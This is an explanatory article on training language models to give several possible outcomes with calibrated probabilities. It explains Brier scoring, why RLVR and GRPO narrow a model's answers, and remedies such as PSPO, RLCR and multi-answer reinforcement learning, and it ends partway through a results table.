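# Training language models to hold several futures open rather than commit to one forecast

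## What it means to keep several futures open

A large language model is a computer program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. People now ask these models about uncertain matters, such as whether a bill will pass, what is causing a set of symptoms, or whether Saturday will be dry enough for an outdoor event. The models usually give one answer, whereas a careful human planner often keeps two or three scenarios in mind, each with a rough likelihood, until they have to decide.

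From the outset, a language model assigns probabilities to different possible continuations of a text. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a probability distribution suits language because several continuations can be correct at once, some more plausible than others. It is much less clear whether training preserves these alternatives or, if it does, whether they affect what the model writes and plans.

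### Branches, hedges and single probabilities

A branch is one distinct account of how things may turn out. "It rains on Saturday and the field floods" is one branch, and "it stays dry" is another. "It may well stay dry" and "dry weather looks likely" are the same branch in different words. Two branches should differ in something people could check later, or in something that would change what they should do.

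Vague hedging doesn't keep several futures open, because it doesn't state the possible outcomes or how likely each one is. "It depends on the weather" names only a source of uncertainty. Hedging a definite answer also conveys little about its probability. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) notes that a reader could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% or 70%. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured how well models' unprompted hedges identify their errors. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, but three quarters of all wrong answers carried no hedge. The hedging scored 0.56 as an error detector, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The study also included questions that left out whom or what they were about, and only 27 of the 471 attempted answers to these stated an assumption or noted the gap. The rest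 chose one reading without saying so.

Adding a probability makes a forecast more informative, but a single probability is complete only for a yes-or-no event. A 40% chance of rain implies a 60% chance of dry weather. With more than two outcomes, a single probability doesn't show how the remaining probability is divided among the others. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient with fever and pain in the lower right abdomen, who may have appendicitis or a kidney stone. "Appendicitis, 50%" does not tell the doctor what else to test for. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reserves "confidence" for the probability that one specific answer is correct and "uncertainty" for the spread of belief over all possible answers. According to *SelfReflect* (2025), an ideal reply would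 summarise all the possibilities the model holds and indicate which it rates most likely.

### How training shapes the answers

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The penalty for each prediction, called cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. If "yes" follows a certain kind of passage seven times in ten and "no" three times, the model minimises its average penalty by giving them probabilities of 70% and 30%. Pretraining therefore teaches the model to give probability to several continuations, but only according to how often they occur in text. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* points out that a model can match token frequencies perfectly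 and still give a false statement a high probability because it is a plausible continuation.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) comes later and works on whole responses. The model writes its reasoning and a final answer. An automatic checker then compares the answer with a known solution, or runs the model's code against tests. In the simplest version, the response gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Training then makes responses like the successful ones more likely.

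A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of responses to the same question and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward to get that response's advantage. (The original version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.) Suppose correct responses earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and two of eight are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct response has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. The update makes the two correct responses more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and that question provides no learning signal.

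A model's answer distribution is the probability of each final answer it can give to a question, regardless of wording. Anyone can estimate it by asking the model the same question a few hundred times and counting the answers. The most probable answer is the mode. For example, Hu and colleagues report that GPT-4o may say 7 more than 60% of the time when a user asks for a random number between 1 and 10, so its mode is 7. In mode collapse, a model loses the less probable answers until repeated samples nearly always give the same one.

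Researchers track such losses with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the correct answer has probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.1, pass@1 is 10%, but pass@16 is about 81%. If training pushes p to zero, the model will never produce the correct answer, however many samples are drawn. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes growing evidence that after RLVR, pass@1 rises while pass@k for large k falls, sometimes below its level before RLVR. *UpSkill* (2026) points to the incentive behind this loss. A model that correctly gives "yes" a 70% chance and "no" a 30% chance scores 70% by always answering "yes", but only 58% by sampling the two answers in proportion.

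### Scoring a probability

A forecaster is calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, it rains on about 40% of the days to which they give a 40% chance of rain. A single day cannot confirm or refute this, so checking calibration requires many forecasts.

The Brier score puts a number on each one. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Take a forecast of 0.4 for rain. If Saturday is dry, the score is (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16. If it is wet, the score is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. When the true chance of rain is 0.4, the forecaster can expect

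0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24.

Rounding the forecast down to "no rain" scores 0 on dry days and 1 on wet ones, for an expected score of 0.40. Raising it to 0.5 gives an expected score of 0.25. No report does better than the true probability, 0.4. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, and it is *strictly* proper because no other report ties. With several outcomes, the usual version adds up the squared errors over all of them, which doubles the figures for a two-outcome event. Some versions also reverse the sign. *Beyond Sharpening* (Fan, 2026) subtracts the summed error from 1, so a higher score is better.

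Calibration alone is fairly easy to achieve. In a town where 40% of Saturdays are wet, a forecaster who says "40%" every week is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster, who can tell Saturdays with a 70% chance of rain from equally common Saturdays with a 10% chance, is also calibrated but more accurate. The first has an expected Brier score of 0.24 and the second 0.15, where lower is better.

Forecasters often combine several models, or several runs of one model, into an ensemble, most simply by averaging their forecasts. The average may well be more accurate than any single forecast, but it can hide the different futures the runs predict. If ten runs each give rain a 40% chance, their average is the same as if four gave it 100% and six gave it 0%.

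### Four places where alternatives can survive

A model can keep several futures open in its answer distribution, which can be observed only over repeated samples, or in a single reply that lists answers with probabilities. It can also represent them in its internal state, meaning the activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer while the model computes. Finally, it can produce a hedged plan, which does acceptably in several futures or keeps a later choice available. The evidence mostly suggests that a model that can do one of these can't necessarily do the others.

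A language model can identify a probability distribution correctly and still sample from it badly. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, described distributions to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. For five of six common families, it could name the family and its parameters for 90% to 100% of the distributions. But when the prompt specified a coin that lands heads with probability 0.005, the model put probability 0.678 on heads when sampling. Larger models did no better without special training. Training aimed at this mismatch reduced the small model's figure to 0.041, which is still about eight times too high.

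A model's answer distribution can also include several futures when a single answer shows only one. If a model would answer "dry" in 60 samples out of 100 and "wet" in the other 40, a user who asks once will probably get "dry", with no sign that the model often answers "wet".

A good set of written answers does not guarantee a good first answer either. Puri and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-8B to list three diagnoses in one reply, and compared it with three separate samples from a version trained to give one. With the list, the share of correct diagnoses rose from 0.62 to 0.79, but top-1 accuracy (here, how often a single pick from the set was correct) fell from 0.50 to 0.42.

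It is harder to tell whether a model holds several futures open internally. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, call a planner "branch-aware" if it keeps several plausible futures open and compares them before committing. They compressed activations into short codes, measured how much information the codes shared, and found traces of correct continuations that the model never wrote. *Before the Choice* (2026) urges caution about such signals. Valid alternatives may be decodable from a hidden state because the model worked out their consequences, because the state encodes the layout of the environment without the model comparing routes through it, or because the researchers' decoder learned to reconstruct them.

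*The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) gives a further reason for doubt. It examined models that reason in continuous vectors instead of words, which in theory could let them hold several candidate solutions at once. Only models trained from scratch to reason in vectors showed signs of holding several candidates. In ordinary models adapted to the format, the candidates collapsed into one, or the model used a shortcut that did not need them.

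A language model may fail to act on information even when it is plainly available. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-20b walk through a text maze with a key and a locked door. They describe three failures in which the model chose to walk into a wall, even though it correctly reported, when questioned separately, that the wall blocked that direction. These three cases illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

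A model's decisions can also contradict its stated probabilities, though this depends a good deal on how capable the model is. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six small models of up to 12 billion parameters on yes-or-no decisions. The model's own probability and the penalties for each kind of error determined a single correct action. When the prompt asked for a direct answer, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions contradicted the probability it gave in the same response. Mentioning the penalties also changed the probabilities, although the evidence was the same. Fine-tuning each model on its own earlier probabilities, paired with the actions they implied, reduced both problems.

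Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found far better agreement between belief and action in the most capable models they tried. They gave a range of models 16 differently worded requests about each case, with cases drawn from kidney-disease screening, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. In the strongest models, a single inferred degree of belief predicted most of the answers, and the probability a model stated when asked directly had over 90% of that predictive power. In weaker models, the stated probability predicted the answers much less well. So the gap between belief and action probably shrinks as models improve, at least for one-step decisions with two options. Neither experiment tested whether the same holds for a plan that has to stay open over many steps.

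### The field and the hall

Suppose an organiser must book a field or a hall for an event on Saturday, and the probability of rain is 0.4. An event in the field is worth 100 if the day is dry and nothing if it rains. An event in the hall is worth 40 if the day is dry and 80 if it rains. For a fee of 10, the organiser can keep both bookings until the weather is known.

| Booking | Dry (0.6) | Wet (0.4) | Expected value |
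|---|---|---|---|
| Field only | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Hall only | 40 | 80 | 56 |
| Both, with the fee of 10 | 90 | 70 | 82 |

The last column weights each payoff by the probability of its weather and adds the results. The rule of expected utility is to choose the option with the highest total, which here is keeping both bookings. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) starts from this rule to link an agent's beliefs to its actions, then loosens it on the grounds that an agent can have genuine beliefs without maximising expected utility exactly.

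A planner that treats "dry" as certain compares only the values in the dry column, which are 100, 40 and 90. The fee looks like waste, so the planner books the field and gives up 82 − 60 = 22 in expectation. Its forecast may be good, and it may have written "rain: 40%" two lines earlier, but it didn't use that probability when choosing a plan.

Hedging is not always right, however. Before the fee, keeping both bookings is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 80 = 92 on average, which is 32 more than booking only the field. If the fee is more than 32, the organiser should book only the field and accept the risk. At a fee of 40, keeping both bookings is worth 52, so a planner that hedges out of habit ends up 8 worse off on average than one that books only the field.

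Okcu and colleagues call this same difference the "expected value of perfect state information". It is the average value of the best choice in each state, minus the value of the best single choice made without knowing the state. They distinguish it from the belief-action gap, which is the value an agent loses by not choosing what its own beliefs favour. An organiser who books only the hall falls 36 short of what full knowledge would bring, with 32 due to not knowing the weather and 4 to a poor choice given the odds. In the maze, letting the model reason before it acted cut the average belief-action gap from 0.467 to 0.268, in units of value inferred from the model's choices, while the value of perfect information rose from 0.214 to 0.314. The model's actions fitted its beliefs better, and the beliefs the researchers decoded from its activations became more spread out.

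How much a hedge is worth depends on the probabilities. If the chance of rain is 10%, knowing the weather in advance is worth only 8, so a fee of 10 is no longer worth paying. With these payoffs, the fee is worth paying whenever the chance of rain is between 12.5% and about 83%. A rough probability is therefore good enough here, but "it might rain" is too vague because it could mean 5% or 50%.

The organiser cannot see Saturday's weather, the most important factor in the choice. This is called partial observability, and a good agent handles it by maintaining a belief state, a probability distribution over the possible states of the world that it updates as evidence arrives. Suppose the barometer falls on Friday, as it does before 80% of wet Saturdays and 20% of dry ones. The probability of rain and a falling barometer is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the probability of dry weather and a falling barometer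 is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The chance of rain is now 0.32 / 0.44, or about 73%. The hall is now a better single booking than the field, but keeping both is still worth the fee, since knowing the weather would now gain the organiser about 16. A planner that committed to "dry" on Thursday and let the hall go can no longer use Friday's evidence to switch.

### What would count as success

A language model trained to keep several futures open has to meet three conditions to show that it can do so reliably on questions less tidy than the weather. First, its branches have to differ in substance, so ten rewordings of one forecast count as one. Second, the probabilities it gives them have to score well against actual outcomes, under both a proper scoring rule and a check of calibration. Otherwise, a model could cover every outcome by listing everything it can think of. Third, decisions that draw on the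 branches have to turn out better than those of a model that commits early, even after counting what was spent on hedging.

Better decisions are the hardest of these to establish, because a planner can choose well without weighing the possible futures. In the field-and-hall example, a planner that always keeps both bookings earns the full 82 without estimating the chance of rain. Distinguishing it from a planner that has weighed both outcomes requires a test that varies the fee and the chance of rain.

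## Why reinforcement learning narrows a model's answers

Evidence that later training narrows what a model learned in pretraining goes back to at least 2024, when Kirk and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the responses people prefer. They found that it made answers less varied both for a single prompt and across prompts, as *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. For a 32-billion-parameter model on the Minerva maths problems, the base model led by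 about 9 points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses probably don't explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 questions it rarely got right from another test, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

Fan's *Beyond Sharpening* traces the narrowing to the quantity that RLVR maximises, pass@1.

### Splitting pass@1 into two parts

Let q(a) be the probability that the model gives final answer a, and let a\* be the correct answer. Pass@1 on that problem is simply q(a\*). Fan's version of the Brier score, in which higher is better, is

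B = 1 − Σ (q(a) − t(a))²,

where t(a) is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other, and the sum runs over all answers. The correct answer contributes (q(a\*) − 1)², which is q(a\*)² − 2q(a\*) + 1. Each wrong answer contributes q(a)². Adding these up and subtracting from 1 gives

B = 2q(a\*) − Σ q(a)².

Moving the sum to the other side and halving everything gives the identity:

pass@1 = q(a\*) = ½B + ½ Σ q(a)².

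The sum of squares is the probability that two independent samples give the same answer. It is 0.5 if the model splits evenly between two answers, 0.82 if it splits 90/10, and 1 if it always gives the same one. The sum doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so a 90/10 split gives 0.82 whether the popular answer is right or wrong. Fan calls half this sum the sharpening term. He also proves that, apart from adding a constant, this is the only way to divide pass@1 into a strictly proper score and a remainder that doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

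The same split applies to each sampled response. A reward r of 1 or 0 equals (r − q(a)) + q(a), where q(a) is the answer's current share of the samples and acts as a bonus. Suppose the correct answer has a 15% share and a popular wrong answer has 50%. The bonus is 0.50 for the wrong answer and 0.15 for the right one. The first part is −0.50 for the wrong answer and +0.85 for the right one, so the totals are 0 and 1, and training on this problem alone would still favour the correct answer. The trouble comes from problems that share the same weights and that the model can't yet distinguish.

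### The 70/30 example

Suppose the problems in a class look alike to the model. The usual method correctly gives answer A for 70% of them, but the other 30% contain a subtle condition that makes B correct. Until the model learns to spot the condition, it has to use the same answer distribution for every problem in the class.

If the model always answers A, its Brier score is 1 on the A problems and −1 on the B problems, which averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40. If it answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, the sum of the squared probabilities is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. It then scores 1.40 − 0.58 = 0.82 on the A problems and 0.60 − 0.58 = 0.02 on the B problems, which averages 0.58 when weighted by how common each type of problem is.

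| Answers | pass@1 | Brier score (higher is better) | Sharpening term | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| A 70%, B 30% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.999 |

"Always A" ranks first on pass@1 but second on the Brier score, so training on either metric moves the model away from the strategy that scores best on the other. Training on pass@1 reduces the probability of B to zero. The damage lasts because a model that never samples B never correctly answers the problems where B is correct, so RLVR has no correct B responses to reinforce, even if the model later becomes able to spot the condition.

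Pretraining doesn't have this flaw because its cross-entropy penalty is a logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper. Fan shows that among objectives that depend only on the probability of the correct answer, the logarithmic score is the only one with no sharpening or flattening part. The original version of GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, sharpens more than plain pass@1, and its bonus grows without limit as an answer's probability approaches 1.

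### Which errors GRPO removes

To see how this affects a real model, Fan divided the errors of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct into four layers, using sampling temperature. At temperature 1 the model samples from its own probabilities, and at 0.6 it picks the more probable tokens more often. Fan trained the model for 150 steps with GRPO, using eight samples per problem, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

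| Layer of error | How Fan measures it | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature noise | Gain in pass@1 from lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| Correct answer most common, but not certain | Further gain from a majority vote over 16 samples | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| Correct answer in the minority | Further gain if someone could pick out a correct sample among the 16 | 15.6% | 16.8% |
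| Correct answer never sampled | Problems with no correct answer in 16 samples | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| All errors at temperature 1 | | 61.2% | 48.6% |

Pass@1 at temperature 1 rose from 0.388 to 0.514, while pass@16 stayed at 0.836. The whole net gain came from removing errors that a user could have removed without training, by lowering the temperature and taking a vote. At temperature 0.6, which already removes some of those errors, pass@1 rose only from 0.515 to 0.557.

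The growth of the minority layer is weaker evidence. Pass@16 didn't change, so the layer's 1.2-point growth comes entirely from the fall in majority-vote accuracy from 0.680 to 0.668, or about six problems out of 500. This makes it safer to conclude that GRPO failed to reduce these errors than that it increased them. On a harder set of competition problems, pass@16 did fall, from 0.567 to 0.537.

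Fan's explanation is that problems where the correct answer is in the minority are outnumbered. Across five small models, they made up only 4.2% to 21.7% of the problems that had both right and wrong samples. For most of the others, concentrating on the most common answer is correct, and because the model uses the same weights for every problem, it also learns to do this where the most common answer is wrong.

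However, some gains in pass@1 have causes other than sharpening. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B went from 0.094 to 0.634 on MATH-500 in 25 steps of GRPO, mainly because it stopped getting stuck in repetition.

### Training without the sharpening term

Fan's remedy, Proper Scoring Policy Optimization (PSPO), removes the sharpening term for most of training. It subtracts from each response's reward the share of the other samples in the group that gave the same answer. Suppose two of eight samples are correct, four share one wrong answer, and two give unique wrong answers. A correct response gets 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86. A response with the common wrong answer gets −3/7, or about −0.43, and one with a unique wrong answer gets 0, whereas GRPO would treat all six wrong responses alike.

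Subtracting the group average as GRPO does would bring back the sharpening term, at a seventh of its weight in a group of eight, so PSPO rescales the penalty to cancel this effect. PSPO can also learn from a group where every response is wrong, by making whichever wrong answer recurs less likely. In roughly the last fifth of training, it gradually restores the sharpening term to improve single-sample accuracy.

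Fan has shown these gains only in simulation. The simulated models are far simpler than language models and choose among five answers to each of 4,000 test problems. In one simulation, nothing in a problem reveals which answer is correct. In another, the problems contain useful clues, but the model learns them ten times more slowly than it learns which answers are common.

| Simulation | Method | Accuracy at temperature 1 | pass@16 |
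|---|---|---|---|
| No clues | GRPO | 0.644 | 0.645 |
| No clues | PSPO, no sharpening | 0.466 | 0.903 |
| No clues | PSPO, sharpening restored | 0.623 | 0.708 |
| Slow clues | GRPO | 0.769 | 0.866 |
| Slow clues | PSPO, no sharpening | 0.723 | 0.978 |
| Slow clues | PSPO, sharpening restored | 0.754 | 0.958 |

When the clues are slow to learn, PSPO preserves the rarer answers long enough for the model to learn when they apply. At temperature 0.6, the full method is slightly more accurate than GRPO, at 0.788 against 0.781. But Fan built the slow learning into the simulation, and it is unknown whether this matches real language models. In a third simulation, where the clues are easy to learn, GRPO was slightly more accurate at the same temperature.

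The simulation without clues matters more for keeping several futures open, because two situations that look identical today can turn out differently. In that simulation, restoring the sharpening term undid most of the benefit, and the correct answer's probability fell below 1% in 45% of the problems where it had started in the minority. A forecaster trained this way would probably have to skip the final stage and accept lower accuracy from single samples.

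### Does training have to narrow the answers?

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) models RLVR as shifting probability among a fixed set of solution strategies that all problems share. It proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some of the problems, every update that raises pass@1 lowers success on at least one problem, whatever the training objective. In the 70/30 class, for example, moving the model's probabilities from 70/30 to 90/10 raises pass@1 from 0.58 to 0.66 but cuts success on the B problems from 30% to 10%, so a rule that forbade any such loss would also prevent the gain.

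The theorem doesn't apply if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, because shifting probability to it then doesn't hurt performance on any of them. Liu's model also doesn't allow for training that discovers a new strategy. The results from 2026 conflict on how often real training meets his conditions.

Some results match the earlier findings. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) measured the variety of a small Qwen2.5 model's responses in three ways on six sets of maths problems, and all 18 measurements were lower after GRPO.

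In other experiments, coverage (here, pass@k for large k) rose along with accuracy. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found that pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, report a larger gain for Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths problems, where GRPO raised pass@100 from 62.0% to 73.9%. However, their base model started with unusually low coverage. Fan's instruction-tuned model of the same size reached 83.6% with 16 samples before any GRPO, so the two experiments are hard to compare.

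Khan and colleagues also found that the entropy of the answers, a measure of how spread out they are, fell from 2.45 to 1.35 while coverage rose. The model gave fewer different answers, but more often had a correct one among them. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that falling entropy can mean either that training removed errors or that it removed good alternatives. It uses the term "harmful collapse" only for a loss of distinct successful strategies that comes with lower coverage at large k or weaker performance on unfamiliar problems.

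The length of training seems to explain part of the conflict. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applied reinforcement learning to a base model with a trillion parameters, pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the data, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

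Chen and colleagues argue that most of the later updates can't improve coverage. If one of eight samples is correct, the model's chance of success is probably near 1/8, so pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 samples is correct, is already almost 1. More training on that problem only concentrates the answers. They found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but more problems went from solvable to failing all 256 attempts.

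The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model it starts from. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), it sharpened a model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions. It raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint.

Supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model more than reinforcement learning does. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much the answers of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, to the same prompt differed in meaning after each stage of training. In the version trained to reason before answering, fine-tuning on solutions from two teacher models removed 62% of the base model's variety. Training on preferred and rejected answers removed another 4%, and reinforcement learning restored about 4%. In the general-purpose version, the same three stages removed 38%,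 23% and 5%. Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% of the variety, but solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school maths problems, against 93% for the reasoning version. Fine-tuning uses the same proper score as pretraining, but that score only trains a model to match its data, and solutions from two teachers cover a narrow range.

### Remedies tested on language models

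Several other methods have preserved or widened coverage in real language models. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng et al., 2026) replaces pass@1 as the training objective with an approximation to its logarithm. Raising the success rate on a problem from 1% to 2% then counts about 35 times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%, rather than the same amount, so training concentrates on problems the model rarely solves. The change is one line of code that divides each update by the group's average reward. With Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on four maths tests, the method's coverage at large k ended above the base model's in seven of eight comparisons, while coverage under GRPO dropped. The method's pass@1 matched or beat GRPO's.

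This is stronger evidence than there is for PSPO, but Fan points out that the method only approximates the logarithm, and that the approximation is poor for rare answers when groups are small. If five answers are correct for 65%, 20%, 8%, 5% and 2% of a class of problems that look alike, then with groups of eight the best policy gives the last three almost no probability.

Chen and colleagues instead train mostly on problems with few or no correct samples. On a set of olympiad problems, this kept pass@256 at the base model's 78.5%, while a basic form of RLVR lowered it to 68.7%. Pass@1 rose from the base model's 28.5% to 37.1%, but GRPO reached 39.6%, so preserving coverage meant slightly lower accuracy.

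Training on varied solutions before reinforcement learning also helps. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solve the same problems by different methods, such as working backwards, and fine-tuned it on its own correct solutions before GRPO. Pass@64 ended between 2.3 and 6.6 points higher than with GRPO alone on six maths tests. However, the solutions to each problem varied in method and still led to a single correct answer. In all these maths experiments, higher coverage means that the right answer is more likely to appear among the samples, which is a weaker property than giving several possible outcomes sound probabilities.

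### When only one answer is right

Someone who asks a maths question usually wants the answer most likely to be correct, and in the 70/30 class "always A" gives them that more often. Some of the lost variety is also just wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues separated the removal of wrong answers from narrowing among correct ones, and found that the former accounted for more than 90% of the loss on one coding test, around 40% on maths, and only 17% on instructions with checkable requirements. High coverage is also of little use to someone who can't tell which of 256 answers is right. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) takes the middle position that sharpening helps on easy problems, but a model needs to keep its variety on problems at the edge of its ability.

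But a majority vote can narrow a model's answers when it is used, without removing the alternatives in training. With enough samples from the 70/30 model, the vote returns A and is right 70% of the time, the same as the model that always says A. Voting takes more computing, but the model can still produce B. On TruthfulQA, however, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, voting lowered the accuracy of every model Karouzos and colleagues tested, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

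Concentrating on one answer is therefore a reasonable goal when the model can tell one problem from another and the user needs a single answer. It is a poor goal for uncertain events, because the missing clue may not exist yet and the 30% is part of the forecast. Training can also reward the separate skill of putting both answers in a single reply.

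## Training a model to give several answers with probabilities

Multi-answer training extends an earlier method that asks for one answer and one probability, so it helps to see why that simpler reward works.

### A reward for one answer and its probability

Ordinary RLVR pays the same for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer, so the model gains nothing by reporting doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier penalty to the reward. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model reasons, answers, looks for ways the answer could be wrong, and writes a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

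R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. At a confidence of 0.8, a correct answer earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 and a wrong one earns −0.64.

RLCR rewards correctness as well as calibration. With the calibration penalty alone, a model could score perfectly by giving an absurd answer with a confidence of 0. If an answer has probability p of being correct, stating a confidence of p maximizes the expected reward, which is then p − p(1 − p) = p². A diagnosis with a 50% chance of being correct gets an average reward of 0.25, one with a 30% chance gets 0.09, and a deliberate error gets 0. The model therefore does best by giving its most probable answer and stating that answer's probability as its confidence.

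The logarithmic score doesn't have this property, because its penalties have no upper limit. If a logarithmic penalty replaced the Brier penalty, an honest 50% answer would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 that a deliberately wrong answer earns.

Damani and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotPotQA, a test whose questions each draw on two paragraphs. They removed one, both or neither of those paragraphs, so that some questions became hard or impossible to answer with confidence. They measured expected calibration error, which sorts answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighted by the number of answers in each. The error was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 with RLVR, while accuracy was 62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% with RLVR. On six other datasets, the error was 0.21 with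 RLCR, 0.46 with RLVR and 0.40 for the untrained model. Most of the improvement came from the reward, since asking the RLVR model to analyse its own doubts only lowered its error on HotPotQA to 0.34.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) got much the same result with an algebraically equivalent reward. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, the reward was 2q − q² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. Calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%.

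But a model trained with RLCR still gives only one answer per reply. Damani and colleagues sampled the trained model repeatedly, averaged the confidence it gave each distinct answer, and added up the averages. If only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 1. It stayed close to 1 on HotPotQA but went above 1 on datasets the model hadn't trained on, so the model was sometimes confident in several contradictory answers. Because each reply contained only one answer, the reward didn't require the model's confidence in different answers to be consistent.

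### Rewarding the whole list

In multi-answer reinforcement learning, Puri and colleagues instead ask for K different answers in one reply, each with its own confidence. (The paper appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning as *Escaping the Mode*.) There are two versions. Multi-answer RLVR pays one point for each correct answer in the list. Multi-answer RLCR also subtracts a "Multi-Brier" term, which is the average squared error of the confidences:

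R = Σ cᵢ − (1/K) Σ (qᵢ − cᵢ)².

With K = 1, this is the RLCR reward again.

One reply from the trained model lists three diagnoses for an underweight patient with a fever who is coughing up blood. Suppose only pneumonia is correct.

| Diagnosis | Confidence | Correct | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 0.4 | no | 0.16 |
| Pneumonia | 0.3 | yes | 0.49 |
| Bronchitis | 0.3 | no | 0.09 |

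The errors add up to 0.74 and average about 0.25, so the reward is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Putting 0.9 on tuberculosis and 0.05 on each of the others would have reduced the reward to 0.43. Under single-answer RLCR, the reward for "tuberculosis, 0.4" would have been −0.16, whether the model ranked pneumonia second or gave it no probability.

The incentives carry over from the single-answer case. With three answers, if each stated confidence equals the answer's probability p, that answer adds (2p + p²)/3 to the expected reward. This rises with p, so the best list is the three most probable answers. Their order doesn't affect the reward, so listing pneumonia first gives the same reward as listing it third.

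A list that repeats an answer earns no reward. When a question has only one correct answer, a list whose confidences add up to more than 1 loses the formatting part of the reward.

### Results on three tests

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B separately for three tasks, with three answers per list. In DDXPlus, the model gets a patient's symptoms and history and lists plausible diagnoses, several of which may be acceptable. HotPotQA questions have one correct answer, but they always removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to find it, so the model often can't work it out. In MBPP, the model writes short Python programs, and many different programs can pass the tests for a problem.

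The table compares three ways of getting three answers with RLVR: sampling a single-answer model three times, asking that same model for a list, and training a model to write lists. Coverage measures how many answers are correct. Coverage and distinct answers are counts out of three on MBPP, but Puri and colleagues define them as shares on the other two tests.

| Test | Method | Coverage | Distinct answers | Tokens | Top-1 accuracy |
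|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | Three samples | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1,191 | 0.50 |
| DDXPlus | Prompted for a list | 0.67 | 0.99 | 695 | 0.42 |
| DDXPlus | Trained on lists | 0.79 | 1.00 | 677 | 0.42 |
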